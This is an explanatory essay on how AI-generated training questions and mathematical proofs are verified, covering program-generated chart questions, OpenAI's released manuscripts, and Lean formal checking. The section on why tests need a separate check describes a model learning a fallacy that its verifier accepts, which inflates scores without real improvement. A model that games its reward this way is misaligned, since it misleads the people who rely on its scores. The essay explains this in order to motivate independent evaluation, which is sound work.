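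A system that makes its own problems also needs reliable answers to them. In *A-RSI*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs that generate questions about charts, tables and shapes. One program might choose the values 18 and 11, draw them as bars, ask for the difference and store 7 as the answer. The program computes the answer from the stored values, while the model in training sees only the picture. A mistake in reading the picture therefore can't affect the stored answer, whereas it could if the model voted on the answer.

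A mistake in a program can make the answers it generates wrong. The same base model wrote the programs and was the starting point for training, so a misconception could affect both the programs and the trained model. Liu and colleagues therefore audited the generated answers separately. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all right, the overall error rate is probably below 1%, but one faulty program still makes every question of its kind unreliable. An auditor should therefore check several answers from each program, not just a random sample from the whole collection.

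The system replaced the whole question set when too few questions in the training log still had both right and wrong attempts. This raised the average score of a version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 11 tests from 57.77 to 61.05, using 800 new questions. Replacing the questions at every stage used 3,200 new questions and reached 60.64. After six stages, the system scored 60.40, compared with 58.35 for continued practice on the old questions. Using new questions clearly mattered more than exactly when they were introduced, and choosing them by difficulty did no better than choosing them at random.

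Liu and colleagues also checked where the gain came from. Their reward penalises attempts that run into the length limit, so the score can rise because the model finishes more answers, not because it gets more of them right. They therefore separate the answers that the model now finishes from those it already finished but changed from wrong to right. Only the corrected answers could be evidence of better reasoning, and the model may already have given even those occasionally.

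### Results with and without a formal proof

Research problems have no answer key. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

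Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but not all. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others could contain errors, and The Free Press Journal notes that nobody outside the company has verified the claims. The distinction matters because reviewers who miss even a small share of flawed proofs can end up accepting many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a flawed proof for each of the rest. Reviewers who miss 1% of the flawed proofs would accept 37, or 11% of all the proofs they accept. If they miss 10%, more than half of the accepted proofs would be flawed.

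In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. It warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six likely solutions and later withdrew one.

A Lean proof removes this uncertainty about the steps but not about the statement being proved. OpenAI said that the model itself had translated the arguments for ten earlier results into Lean, in an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It doesn't matter who writes the proof, because Lean checks it. But if the model also writes the formal statement, a mathematician must still confirm that it expresses the original problem and that its definitions mean what they should. That is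 usually much less work than checking the proof.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth knowing. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that verifying a proof is different from understanding its ideas. It also reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted do not endorse testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, and they have asked the companies to stop.

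### Why the test needs a different check

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including mistakes that the check lets through. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are correct, and a verifier accepts these and almost nothing else. If training teaches the model no mathematics but leads it to use a fallacy that gets another 40% of its proofs accepted, the score rises from 10% to 50%. Testing on new problems would not reveal the failure, because the verifier would accept the fallacy there too. Only a check that does not accept the same fallacy would show that the share of correct proofs was still 10%.

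Yang and colleagues describe the same danger in systems where the model and its evaluator both keep changing. The two may adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stagnates or declines. The researchers recommend measuring the quality of the feedback separately from the model's ability.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* includes both weak and strong evidence of this kind. Critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96 according to the meta-verifier, but the meta-verifier's ratings were part of the reward. Shao and colleagues also used their own verifier to compare the generator with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems. Their generator won in every category, but only it had been trained to satisfy that verifier. The mathematicians' grades are much better evidence because they played no direct part in the generator's reward.

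Lean is the main exception. It almost never accepts a flawed proof, so a model has little to exploit during training, and researchers can use it for both training and testing. The test problems must still be new, and people should check the formal statements. Hubert and colleagues kept the test problems out of the training data and used formal statements that people had written by hand.

If a model learns to reach right answers by unsound shortcuts, the shortcuts will look like progress on a test that only compares answers with a key, so someone has to examine the reasoning as well. This examination can be far slower and more expensive per attempt than the check used in training, because it has to cover only a few hundred attempts at test problems, while the training check may have to cover millions.
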